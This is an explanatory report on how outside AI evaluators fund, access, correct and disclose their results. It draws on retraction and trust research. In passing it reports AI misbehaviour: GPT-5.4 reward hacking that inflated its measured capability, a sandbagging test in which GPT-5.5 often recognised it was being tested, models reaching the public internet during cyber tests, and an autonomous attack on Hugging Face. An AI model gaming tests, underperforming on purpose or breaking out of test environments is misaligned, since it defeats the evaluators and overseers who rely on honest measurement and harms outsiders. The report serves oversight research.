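# Correction, withdrawal and disclosure rules for third-party AI evaluators

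## Outside evaluators, their readers and the ways a result can be wrong

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model it did not build. Developers, the companies that build the models, run their own tests before release. For several years, some developers have also let outsiders test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. The outsiders publish results (scores, estimates and findings) that developers, investors and governments use to make decisions. Some results turn out to be wrong, and an evaluator's options then depend a good deal on who it is, who pays it, and whose permission it needed to run the tests.

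### Evaluators, money and access

Most private evaluators are small non-profits with a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers risk losing control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. SecureBio tests for biological risk, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research looks for scheming, Irregular tests hacking ability, and the research group Epoch AI runs tests and tracks trends across the industry. The consultancy Accenture has begun doing evaluations for the developer Anthropic, and universities have groups such as Princeton's HAL. The field is tiny, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialist non-profits and government institutes together have a few hundred full-time staff.

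The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government evaluator with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Both countries belong to a ten-member international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators. Member institutes do not necessarily run tests themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records do not show that it ran a model. An institute that does not run the models may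 have to ask somebody else to rerun the test when a number looks wrong.

Evaluators' funding comes mainly from philanthropy and from AI developers. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, a regulator. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Other evaluators do accept developers' money. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor payment or usage credits, which some decline, and its rule is that payment never depends on the findings. Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the developer's goodwill if it wants early access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this can pressure evaluators to soften what they write.

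Evaluators have usually had "black-box" access, which means they send the model inputs and read its outputs. Deeper access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal computations, training records and interviews with staff. Testing has rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and often only days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some reviews have had better access, such as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which checked part of an Anthropic risk report. Its reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

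Outside evaluators gained wider access in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were unimpressed. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed free to talk to employees.

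Editorial control is the right to decide what a report says and whether it is published. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require outside testers to get its written approval before they publish or disclose their work. On its face, this requirement covers corrections as well as original reports. The newer terms are looser. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project in which Transluce controls its own text. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce made a mistake about one of those models, the public would see neither the mistake nor the correction, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)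 describes a longer placement of six people for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits under which they worked.

### From a test run to a legislator

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The grader applies the rule, and may be a program, a person or another AI model. The harness is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry after a failure. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out the model's best performance.

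A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved a score. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, the model completed the whole 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The observed rate is 30%, but with only ten attempts, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60%. If AISI repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for other sources of error such as a broken grader.

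A single review step roughly halved METR's "time horizon" estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a set rate, commonly half the time. To estimate it, METR collects tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, runs the model on them inside a harness, and grades the attempts. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length where the curve crosses the chosen rate. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some apparent successes were reward hacking, meaning the model had taken a shortcut that passed grading without doing the work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

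If nobody had looked, the evaluator would have published the 13-hour figure on its website, along with the method and the interval. Such results often then appear in the developer's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI said in its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside findings there where it can, as it did for its o3 model. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards tend to give little detail about method and that some do not name the evaluator. A reader of the card could therefore easily have seen the 13-hour figure without the details that might have raised doubts.

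Evaluation results also reach journalists and politicians, who react to them. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. Less than two weeks later, NPR reported that the assessment had raised alarm in the field and that some people were calling for new regulation. Evaluators are also gaining a more formal role in law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American measures. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. California will give qualified evaluators an official designation but doesn't require developers to hire one. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill of July 2026, licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six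 months.

An evaluator can correct a result on its own web page in an afternoon, but system cards, news stories and briefings for legislators that quote the result will still contain the old number until someone tells the people responsible for them.

### What can go wrong

The faults fall into seven groups. The examples are illustrations, except for GPT-5.4.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
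| Broken test questions | A coding task lacks a file that the model needs, so no one could solve it. | Score too low |
| Faulty grading | The grader rejects correct code over a detail that the task never mentioned. | Score too low, or too high if the grader is lax |
| Statistical mistakes | An analyst treats ten attempts at one task as if they were ten different tasks. | False precision, sometimes a wrong estimate |
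| Wrong model settings | The evaluator tests a model at its lowest reasoning setting and reports the score as its best. | Usually too low |
| Cheating scored as success | Reward hacking roughly doubled the first-pass time horizon of GPT-5.4. | Score too high |
| Undisclosed interests | An evaluator takes a developer's money and leaves that out of the report. | Readers trust the result too much |
| Harm done during testing | A model under test breaks into a real company's computers. | Outsiders suffer, even if the score is right |

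Competent organisations make these mistakes. Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and METR made a statistical mistake in its estimates. Harm can also occur during testing. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests by AISI and Irregular.

Test settings deserve more suspicion than they get. When AISI raised the budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's work), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. The right setting also depends on what is being tested. For an August 2026 release, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use the model, and capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper bound. If the settings were swapped,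 the results would look sound but would not measure safety in typical use or the upper bound of capability. An evaluator also may not know which version of a model it tested. Brundage and colleagues describe providers substituting weaker versions under heavy load without notice.

Two other distortions fit less neatly into the table. Contamination means that the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Sandbagging means that the model performs badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by indicating to it that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but this result is harder to interpret because 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised this as a test of its alignment, versus none in the comparison condition.

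A score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high, because developers' own policies tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, and a model wrongly scored just under a threshold may be released without them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, suggests rerunning tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. It reports that reruns reveal implementation mistakes, biased scoring and unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording.

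### Errors and revisions, corrections and withdrawals

A published number can change without anyone having made a mistake. An error is a mistake that made a result wrong when the evaluator published it, given what the evaluator set out to measure. A revision is a change that comes from new data or a better method. METR made a revision when it enlarged its task set, moved to a different software framework and retested models under the new setup, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability went from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which also looks like a revision. GPT-5.4's fall from 13 hours to 6 was neither an error nor a revision, because the review that found the cheating was part of the evaluation. If METR had published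 13 hours as its estimate and found the cheating a month later, the published estimate would have been an error.

Whether a new score is a revision or shows that the original report was wrong depends on what the evaluator claimed. Suppose a better harness later raises a model's score. If the original report gave the score as performance with one named harness and budget, it is still true, and the new score is a revision. If it called the score the limit of what the model can do, and stronger methods were already available, the claim was wrong from the start. OpenAI's playbook likewise calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure. An evaluator could exploit this distinction by calling an embarrassing error an "update", but that is harder if the original report stated its claim precisely.

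The remedies differ too. A correction is a dated public notice that replaces the wrong result and explains the error. A withdrawal is a notice that readers should stop relying on the result. It may offer no replacement, because the raw data may be unsound or the developer may have retired the model. A warning notice falls between the two and applies while a result is under review. A result doesn't need any of these notices just because it is old. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change, so an expired finding may have been correct when it was issued.

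### Three older fields

Other fields have spent decades on these problems. Scientific journals correct and retract papers. Medical researchers are supposed to register a clinical trial before they know its results, by recording its plan and the main outcome it will measure in a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. Investors and regulators rely on credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, to judge how likely a borrower is to default.

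Evaluations are most easily compared to journal articles, since both contain empirical claims that other people build on. But a journal retraction can take years, which is too slow when a developer may replace a model within months. Errors about obsolete models still matter, because evaluators draw trend lines through old results, and a wrong result from last year distorts the forecast for next year. Secrecy is a bigger difference. Readers of a journal article can often check its methods and sometimes its data. Evaluators keep many test questions private, because published questions end up in training data, so outsiders are less likely to catch a mistake and evaluators have to do more of the checking themselves.

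Registries address a temptation that evaluators share with drug companies. An evaluator who can choose among many harnesses, budgets and groups of tasks after seeing the scores can find a reassuring number or an alarming one. Secrecy is an obstacle here too, though an evaluator could file a confidential plan with a trusted body. Other obstacles are harder to overcome. A tester with a few days of access has little time to write a plan, and one looking for unexpected failures cannot name them in advance. Developers have also updated models during evaluations, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

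Rating agencies are the closest comparison on money and power. The borrower typically pays for the rating and supplies confidential information, and governments wrote ratings into financial rules. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that then collapsed. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar warning from financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit. The comparison fits METR badly on payment, since METR takes none, but well on dependence on the company being assessed. Evaluators have less power than rating agencies in one respect, because many borrowers cannot sell their bonds without a rating, whereas most developers can still release a model without an outside test. Defaults also eventually reveal bad ratings, but many AI findings concern disasters that may never happen. A mistake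 in those findings may surface only if someone reruns the test, which requires the developer's permission if the model is unreleased or retired.

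## What admitting an error does to credibility

An evaluator that finds a mistake in its own published result may be the only party that knows about it. It can publish a correction, or say nothing and hope that nobody reruns the test. A correction helps readers, but it is less clear whether it helps the evaluator, and small organisations that depend on their credibility have reason to worry about its effect on them.

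Nobody appears to have measured what happens to AI evaluators that correct themselves. The closest evidence concerns scientists and news organisations, and most of it is more reassuring than someone who has just found a mistake would expect. However, one good experiment and a recent political case point the other way.

### When scientists retract their own work

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists mostly stop citing it. An evaluator would also want to know what happens to the author's other work. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied this using the Web of Science, a large index of journal articles and the citations between them. They took 667 retracted papers, left out authors with more than one retraction, and gathered about 45,000 earlier papers by the remaining 1,737 authors. They matched these with control papers from the same field and year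 that had been cited at nearly the same rate before the retraction, then compared citations to the two groups afterward.

Lu and colleagues found that when a paper was retracted and its authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers lost 6.9% of their yearly citations on average. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five or more. When the authors had reported the problem, there was no significant loss to their earlier papers, and the best estimate after five years was about zero. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations either way, but self-reporting seemed to protect the authors' other work. This matters because the average author had 26 earlier papers, and small losses on each added up to nearly as many lost citations as on the retracted paper.

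Authors choose whether to report themselves, and only 22% of the retractions in the index were self-reported. These authors' mistakes were probably more innocent than those of people who get caught. Lu and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out with their data.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared retractions for honest mistakes with retractions for misconduct. After a retraction, citations to a faculty member's earlier articles fell by about 10% relative to those of comparable scientists. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) cites the same average drop from earlier research, and puts it at 20% where the retraction involved misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues found that citations fell more for eminent scientists than for obscure ones after misconduct,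 but found no such difference after honest mistakes. A well-known evaluator therefore needn't assume that its fame will make an honest mistake more damaging to its credibility.

Admitting an error probably appears to help credibility partly because honest errors damage it less than dishonest ones. This still helps evaluators, whose errors are mostly honest, if readers can tell that they are. Outsiders can't observe motives, so a prompt, voluntary admission is one of the few signs of honesty they have.

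### What readers make of an admission

Survey experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers write the story and decide who admits what. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults about an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting result. Respondents rated X's ability and ethics, then rated them again after each of several sequels. In one sequel, X tried and failed to replicate the result, and published the failure. Ratings of X's ability rose by 0.26 and ratings of X's ethics by 0.44, measured in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

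When X dismissed the failure instead, X's perceived ability fell by 0.34 and perceived ethics by 0.29. In another sequel, an independent scientist confirmed the original result, which raised X's perceived ability by 0.27. Publishing their own failure raised X's perceived ability by about as much. Results were similar in smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers.

These numbers support only tentative conclusions. The respondents knew nothing else about X, and they saw the honourable and dishonourable sequels one after another, which makes the honourable one easy to spot. Also, X's study may have failed to replicate through bad luck even if X did everything properly, whereas an evaluator whose grader rejected correct answers has been at least a little careless.

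*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) presented scenarios to 281 published scientists and found that they overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt someone's reputation. It also found that admitting to having been wrong did less harm than refusing to admit it. Reduced harm is a weaker finding than the gains Researcher X enjoyed, but probably a safer one for an evaluator to plan around.

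Admitting an error can raise some parts of trust and lower others. *Disclose your flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) studied reactions to a science blogger who had overgeneralised some results. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports in its summary of that study that when the blogger admitted the error, readers rated the blogger's expertise lower but integrity and benevolence higher. This trade-off is uncomfortable for evaluators, because policymakers go to them for their expertise.

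Altenmüller and colleagues then ran two experiments in German and found that self-criticism did not lower ratings of expertise. The second is more useful because it included a neutral version. Participants read an interview in which a psychologist discussed an old study of his and either voiced doubts about the findings, insisted that they were definite, or said nothing about their certainty. On a six-point scale of integrity and benevolence, the doubter scored 5.00, the one who said nothing 4.79 and the insister 4.23. With 288 people in this comparison, the difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant. Ratings of expertise followed the same pattern. Compared with saying nothing, voicing doubts improved the psychologist's ratings little if at all, and insisting lowered them considerably. However, the doubter only called his findings preliminary and did not admit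 a specific error.

Another interview in the same experiment concerned reforms to research methods. Participants rated the credibility of a psychologist's future work at 4.31 if the psychologist promised to adopt the reforms, 3.76 if undecided, and 3.46 if unwilling. In the first experiment, with 337 participants, a promise of major reforms impressed people no more than a promise of minor ones. These results give evaluators a reason to say in each correction what they have changed to prevent the error from recurring. Readers should be wary, though, because a vague promise may persuade them as much as a real repair.

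Newer experiments mostly agree. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,034 participants in all and found that people put more trust in scientists described as intellectually humble. In other recent experiments, Americans read news stories about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. They trusted the scientist more when the scientist said the finding looked wrong than when the scientist stood by it or declined to comment, but their trust in science as a whole did not rise. Students seem to respond to professors in a similar way. According to the University of Houston's *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It* (2026), professors who seemed more willing to admit being wrong got higher ratings for competence and as possible mentors.

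Research summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that scientists who share their failures online come across as warmer and more open. But a failed experiment that nobody relied on is easy to admit, so the finding is only weak evidence of how people would react to an evaluator withdrawing a number that a minister has already quoted.

Evidence that admitting an error can reduce credibility comes from journalism, where the admission concerned a specific published falsehood. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (*The Corrections Dilemma*, 2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Some participants then saw the CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

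In the control group, 63% still thought the claim at least somewhat accurate. The outsider's doubts reduced this to 53%, and the CBC's own retraction reduced it to 19%. But the retraction also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 on a four-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in nine moving down one point. In terms of Cohen's d, the gain in accuracy was 0.91 and the loss of trust was 0.12, so the retraction seems to have helped the public a lot and hurt the CBC a little.

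The outsider's criticism alone reduced trust in the CBC by only 0.06 points, and adding a retraction made the loss significantly larger. A broadcaster concerned only with trust would therefore have done better not to retract, even after being criticized. Retracting before the criticism didn't help either. Trust fell by 0.17 points when participants saw the retraction first and by 0.14 when they saw the criticism first, a difference that chance could easily produce.

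Freitag and colleagues' study has limitations, though they do not invalidate its result. It tested one story from one broadcaster that few Americans know well, and it measured trust immediately afterwards. The critic in the study only asked pointed questions and did not prove the story false.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison group knew. Readers learn from an admission that the organisation got something wrong, which lowers their opinion of its competence, and that it is willing to say so, which raises their opinion of its honesty. The control group in the CBC experiment never heard about the error, so the comparison captured both effects of the retraction, and the negative one was larger.

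In the retraction data, the scientific community learned of the error whether or not the authors reported it. Self-reporting could change only how honest the authors seemed, so it could hardly harm their credibility. The same goes for the Americans who read about failed replications, since they already knew about the failure when they saw the scientist's reply. Hendriks and colleagues measured perceived competence and honesty separately and found that admitting an error lowered competence but raised honesty.

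The case of Researcher X fits this account less well, because respondents did not know at first that anything was wrong, and their opinion of X still improved. The most likely reason is that people attach little blame to a failed replication. The studies also asked different questions. Freitag and colleagues asked whether the CBC would report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly", which is mostly a question about competence, and a retraction is evidence of a lapse in competence.

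An evaluator deciding whether to correct an error therefore has to guess how likely it is to come out anyway. If being caught hiding the error would lose three times as much trust as correcting it, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. Nobody knows the real ratio. If self-reporting does as little damage as the citation data suggest, almost any risk of exposure is a reason to confess. But even certain exposure would not be a reason to confess if it led to no more than the mild criticism in the CBC experiment. No participant in that experiment saw the CBC caught concealing an error it knew about, which is the outcome an evaluator should fear most.

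Outsiders are less likely to discover an evaluator's errors when test questions are private and access to models is restricted, so self-interest is a weak reason to publish corrections in those cases. A stronger reason is that the CBC's own retraction shifted readers' beliefs more than four times as far as the critic's doubts did. If an evaluator leaves it to critics to correct its errors, many readers will go on believing the wrong number.

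None of these experiments used officials or legislators as subjects, and there appears to be no published experiment on how they react when a technical adviser corrects itself. The effect could go either way. Officials deal with the same evaluator repeatedly, so they can judge it on its record, and some have staff who read the methods. But many also have a position to defend. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) argues that people trust a source less for admitting uncertainty when the evidence supports what they already believe. A legislator who has built a speech on an alarming score may resent the evaluator that withdraws it. The legislator's opponents will welcome the correction, but may remember mainly that the evaluator was wrong.

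### The jobs figures of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published its monthly jobs report. The report put July job growth at 73,000 and cut the earlier figures for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000. Trump said, without offering evidence, that the bureau had rigged the numbers to make him and the Republicans look bad.

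The bureau's new figures for May and June were revisions, not an admission of error. The bureau surveys employers each month, publishes a first estimate before all of them have answered, and updates that estimate in the following two months as late answers arrive. Once a year it also checks its totals against tax records. The May and June revisions were unusually large, which made the accusation easier to believe. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the bureau in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless".

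Announcing in advance that its numbers will change may not protect an evaluator from accusations of manipulation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its job figures on a known schedule for decades, and its monthly reports explained why earlier figures had changed. In August 2024, on a date set beforehand, the bureau announced that its yearly check suggested it had overcounted jobs by 818,000. Trump, then a candidate, accused the Biden administration of manipulating the statistics.

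Advance notice does not stop an attacker who has a motive and the power to dismiss people, but it may still help with everyone else. Because the routine was on record, economists and former officials could explain it the same day, and reporters could check what they said. A single case can't show whether this preserved much public trust.

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 science with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal could cancel some of the gain or even reduce trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty from the start also eroded trust in some contexts. An evaluator that warns readers to expect revisions may therefore lose a little trust immediately but avoid losing more later. That seems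 sensible for an organisation that knows its estimates will change, but the experiments don't establish how the two losses compare.

If an evaluator always revises on a schedule, say in March and September, critics will also find it harder to claim that it timed a revision to hurt a product launch or help a bill. The schedule should apply only to revisions. An evaluator that knows a published number is wrong shouldn't wait until September to correct it.

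The danger also depends on who can punish the evaluator. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the closest parallels to the bureau, because governments can replace their leaders. Governments can't replace the head of METR, but a developer can punish METR by withholding early access to its next model.

### Corrections as ammunition

One can make a serious case for keeping quiet about errors. A developer that dislikes a finding, or a politician who dislikes a bill, can cite last year's correction as a reason to ignore this year's report. The harm also falls on the most careful organisations, because an evaluator that rechecks its old work and publishes ten corrections looks worse, to anyone who only counts corrections, than one that never rechecks anything.

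Each experiment tested a single admission by a given scientist or broadcaster, so the results offer little reassurance to an evaluator whose public changelog will contain many. Lu and colleagues found heavier losses for authors with several retractions. According to *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, only a minority of the top-cited authors with many retractions were still top cited in the most recent year. However, serial retraction often follows fraud, so neither finding is a good guide to what happens when an honest organisation repeatedly corrects its own errors.

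Staying silent about errors does not fully protect an evaluator, because attackers can use routine revisions instead. In the case of the jobs figures, the bureau had no error to admit, but attackers used its routine revisions against it. An evaluator that hid every mistake would still have to publish revisions as its methods improved, and a hostile reader could present those as admissions of error.

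An evaluator that stays silent about its mistakes also gives developers control over whether and when they come to light. A developer can rerun a test on its own model and may hold records of the evaluator's runs, so it is often better placed than anyone else outside the evaluator to find a mistake. It can complain at once about a mistake that made its model look dangerous, or wait until it needs to discredit the evaluator, but it has little reason to mention one that made the model look safe. An evaluator that waited for complaints would therefore correct mostly in the developers' favour, and its published record would gradually come to overstate how safe the models are.

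Independent critics can't be relied on to correct errors that evaluators don't admit, partly because the critics may lose trust too. Stein and Meyersohn, in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, report two studies in which people generally trusted journalists less for showing a claim to be false than for showing it to be true. This finding is about correcting other people, and it gives outsiders a reason not to point out an evaluator's mistakes.

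The damage from criticism also depends on who makes it. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust in COVID-19 science more than criticism from Republicans did, possibly because people expected it less. By the same logic, an evaluator that hides an error risks losing more trust if a respected fellow evaluator discovers it than if a developer with an obvious interest in the matter does.

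An evaluator that has issued many corrections could publish the number of results it rechecked alongside the number it corrected. Ten corrections look bad by themselves but rather good next to four hundred rechecked results, although nobody seems to have tested whether readers see it that way.

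## What to disclose when a result is published

An evaluator may not foresee a grading error, but when it publishes a result it knows who paid, who owns the test and who has seen the questions. If its contracts allow, it can disclose these facts then and avoid a damaging admission later. In January 2025, Epoch AI had to explain who had paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and which company already had the answers. That did not make any published score wrong (the faulty problems that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath are a separate matter).

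### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who had the answers

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems written by mathematicians, without saying that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at its core. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI. It asked before the announcement but received permission only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then updated its paper and made the partnership public, but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could read the solutions.

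Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* supplied those facts the following month. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still unfinished and for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

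Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. The contract did not excuse this, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledged this and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked. This is a good promise, but it would be hard to keep if a later contract gave the sponsor the same control over disclosure of its name. Refusing any contract that keeps the sponsor's identity secret is safest, though some sponsors will then withdraw.

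Readers need to know who paid so that they can judge what the evaluator could lose by publishing an unwelcome result. This includes payment in kind, such as the technical help that OpenAI gave Epoch AI along with money, or the free model use that METR accepts. Knowing the amount would also help, since an evaluator can easily survive losing a sponsor that supplies 2% of its budget, but Epoch AI did not say how much OpenAI paid.

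Who owns the test set affects who can find mistakes in it. OpenAI can inspect the questions its models fail. If a faulty question wrongly marks down a rival's model, the rival can't inspect the question and will probably never know.

Knowing whether the developer had access to the questions and answers helps a reader judge whether a high score shows skill or preparation. OpenAI ran its own FrontierMath tests of o3 without Epoch AI's involvement, and the two organisations' results differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page of scores and methods, suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. A reader who knows about OpenAI's access can also consider the possibility that its models had trained on the problems. Epoch AI's account contains no evidence that they had, but it doesn't say whether the contract forbade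 it. A disclosure about access should cover what the developer is allowed to do with the material.

The set of 50 problems was a partial safeguard. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those than on the 250 with known solutions, and the two sets were equally hard, memorised answers would be a likely reason. But 50 problems are too few for a precise comparison. A model that solves 30% of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%, so the check would catch heavy memorisation but miss a slight advantage. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the questions it had received.

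Epoch AI handled disclosure better in a later test, its July 2025 evaluation of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a two-sentence note beside the score, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied free computing credits. It also stated that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept complete editorial independence, and that it publishes all results however the model performs. The note leaves out the amount xAI paid, but it contains most of what the FrontierMath contributors had to wait for. Epoch AI also keeps a notice on the page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

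### What the evaluator could see

If an evaluator reports that it found no problem, readers need to know how thoroughly it could look. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the second visit. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. A reader who knows about these limits will treat the absence of a finding as weaker evidence that there was no problem.

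A report should give the number of staff, the time they had, the systems and records they could use, and whatever they requested and didn't get. The refusals are probably the most informative, because a list of what a developer granted can look generous even if it lacks an essential log. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators a reason for each refusal. Evaluators could publish those reasons where security permits.

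### Which model, with which settings

IBM's researchers report that two tests with the same name can produce scores up to 20 percentage points apart. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a case in which researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses. The researchers could have seen this in minutes if each publisher had named its harness.

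Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. In July 2026, AISI and its foreign counterparts issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It warns that the same model may have materially different abilities on different hosts. The guide recommends recording the host, the model version, the exact version of the test code, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and the temperature (which sets how random the model's answers are). Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary from run to run.

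Evaluators should also disclose whether they tuned their prompts on the questions they used for the final score. Tuning on those questions inflates the score because the prompts become fitted to them. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest.

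The right settings for an evaluation depend on the claim it is meant to support. OpenAI recommends that each report state whether it is estimating what a model can do at its best, comparing models, or testing safeguards. Using one standard harness for every model makes a comparison fair but may understate what some of the models can do. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should call the score a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. For example, if a model completes an attack in only 5% of attempts but each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average, which many criminals could afford.

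### How sure the evaluator is

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost every evaluation include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. But comparing the intervals is crude when both models answered the same questions. An interval for the difference between their scores, calculated question by question, is usually more precise, and an evaluator that ranks models should publish it.

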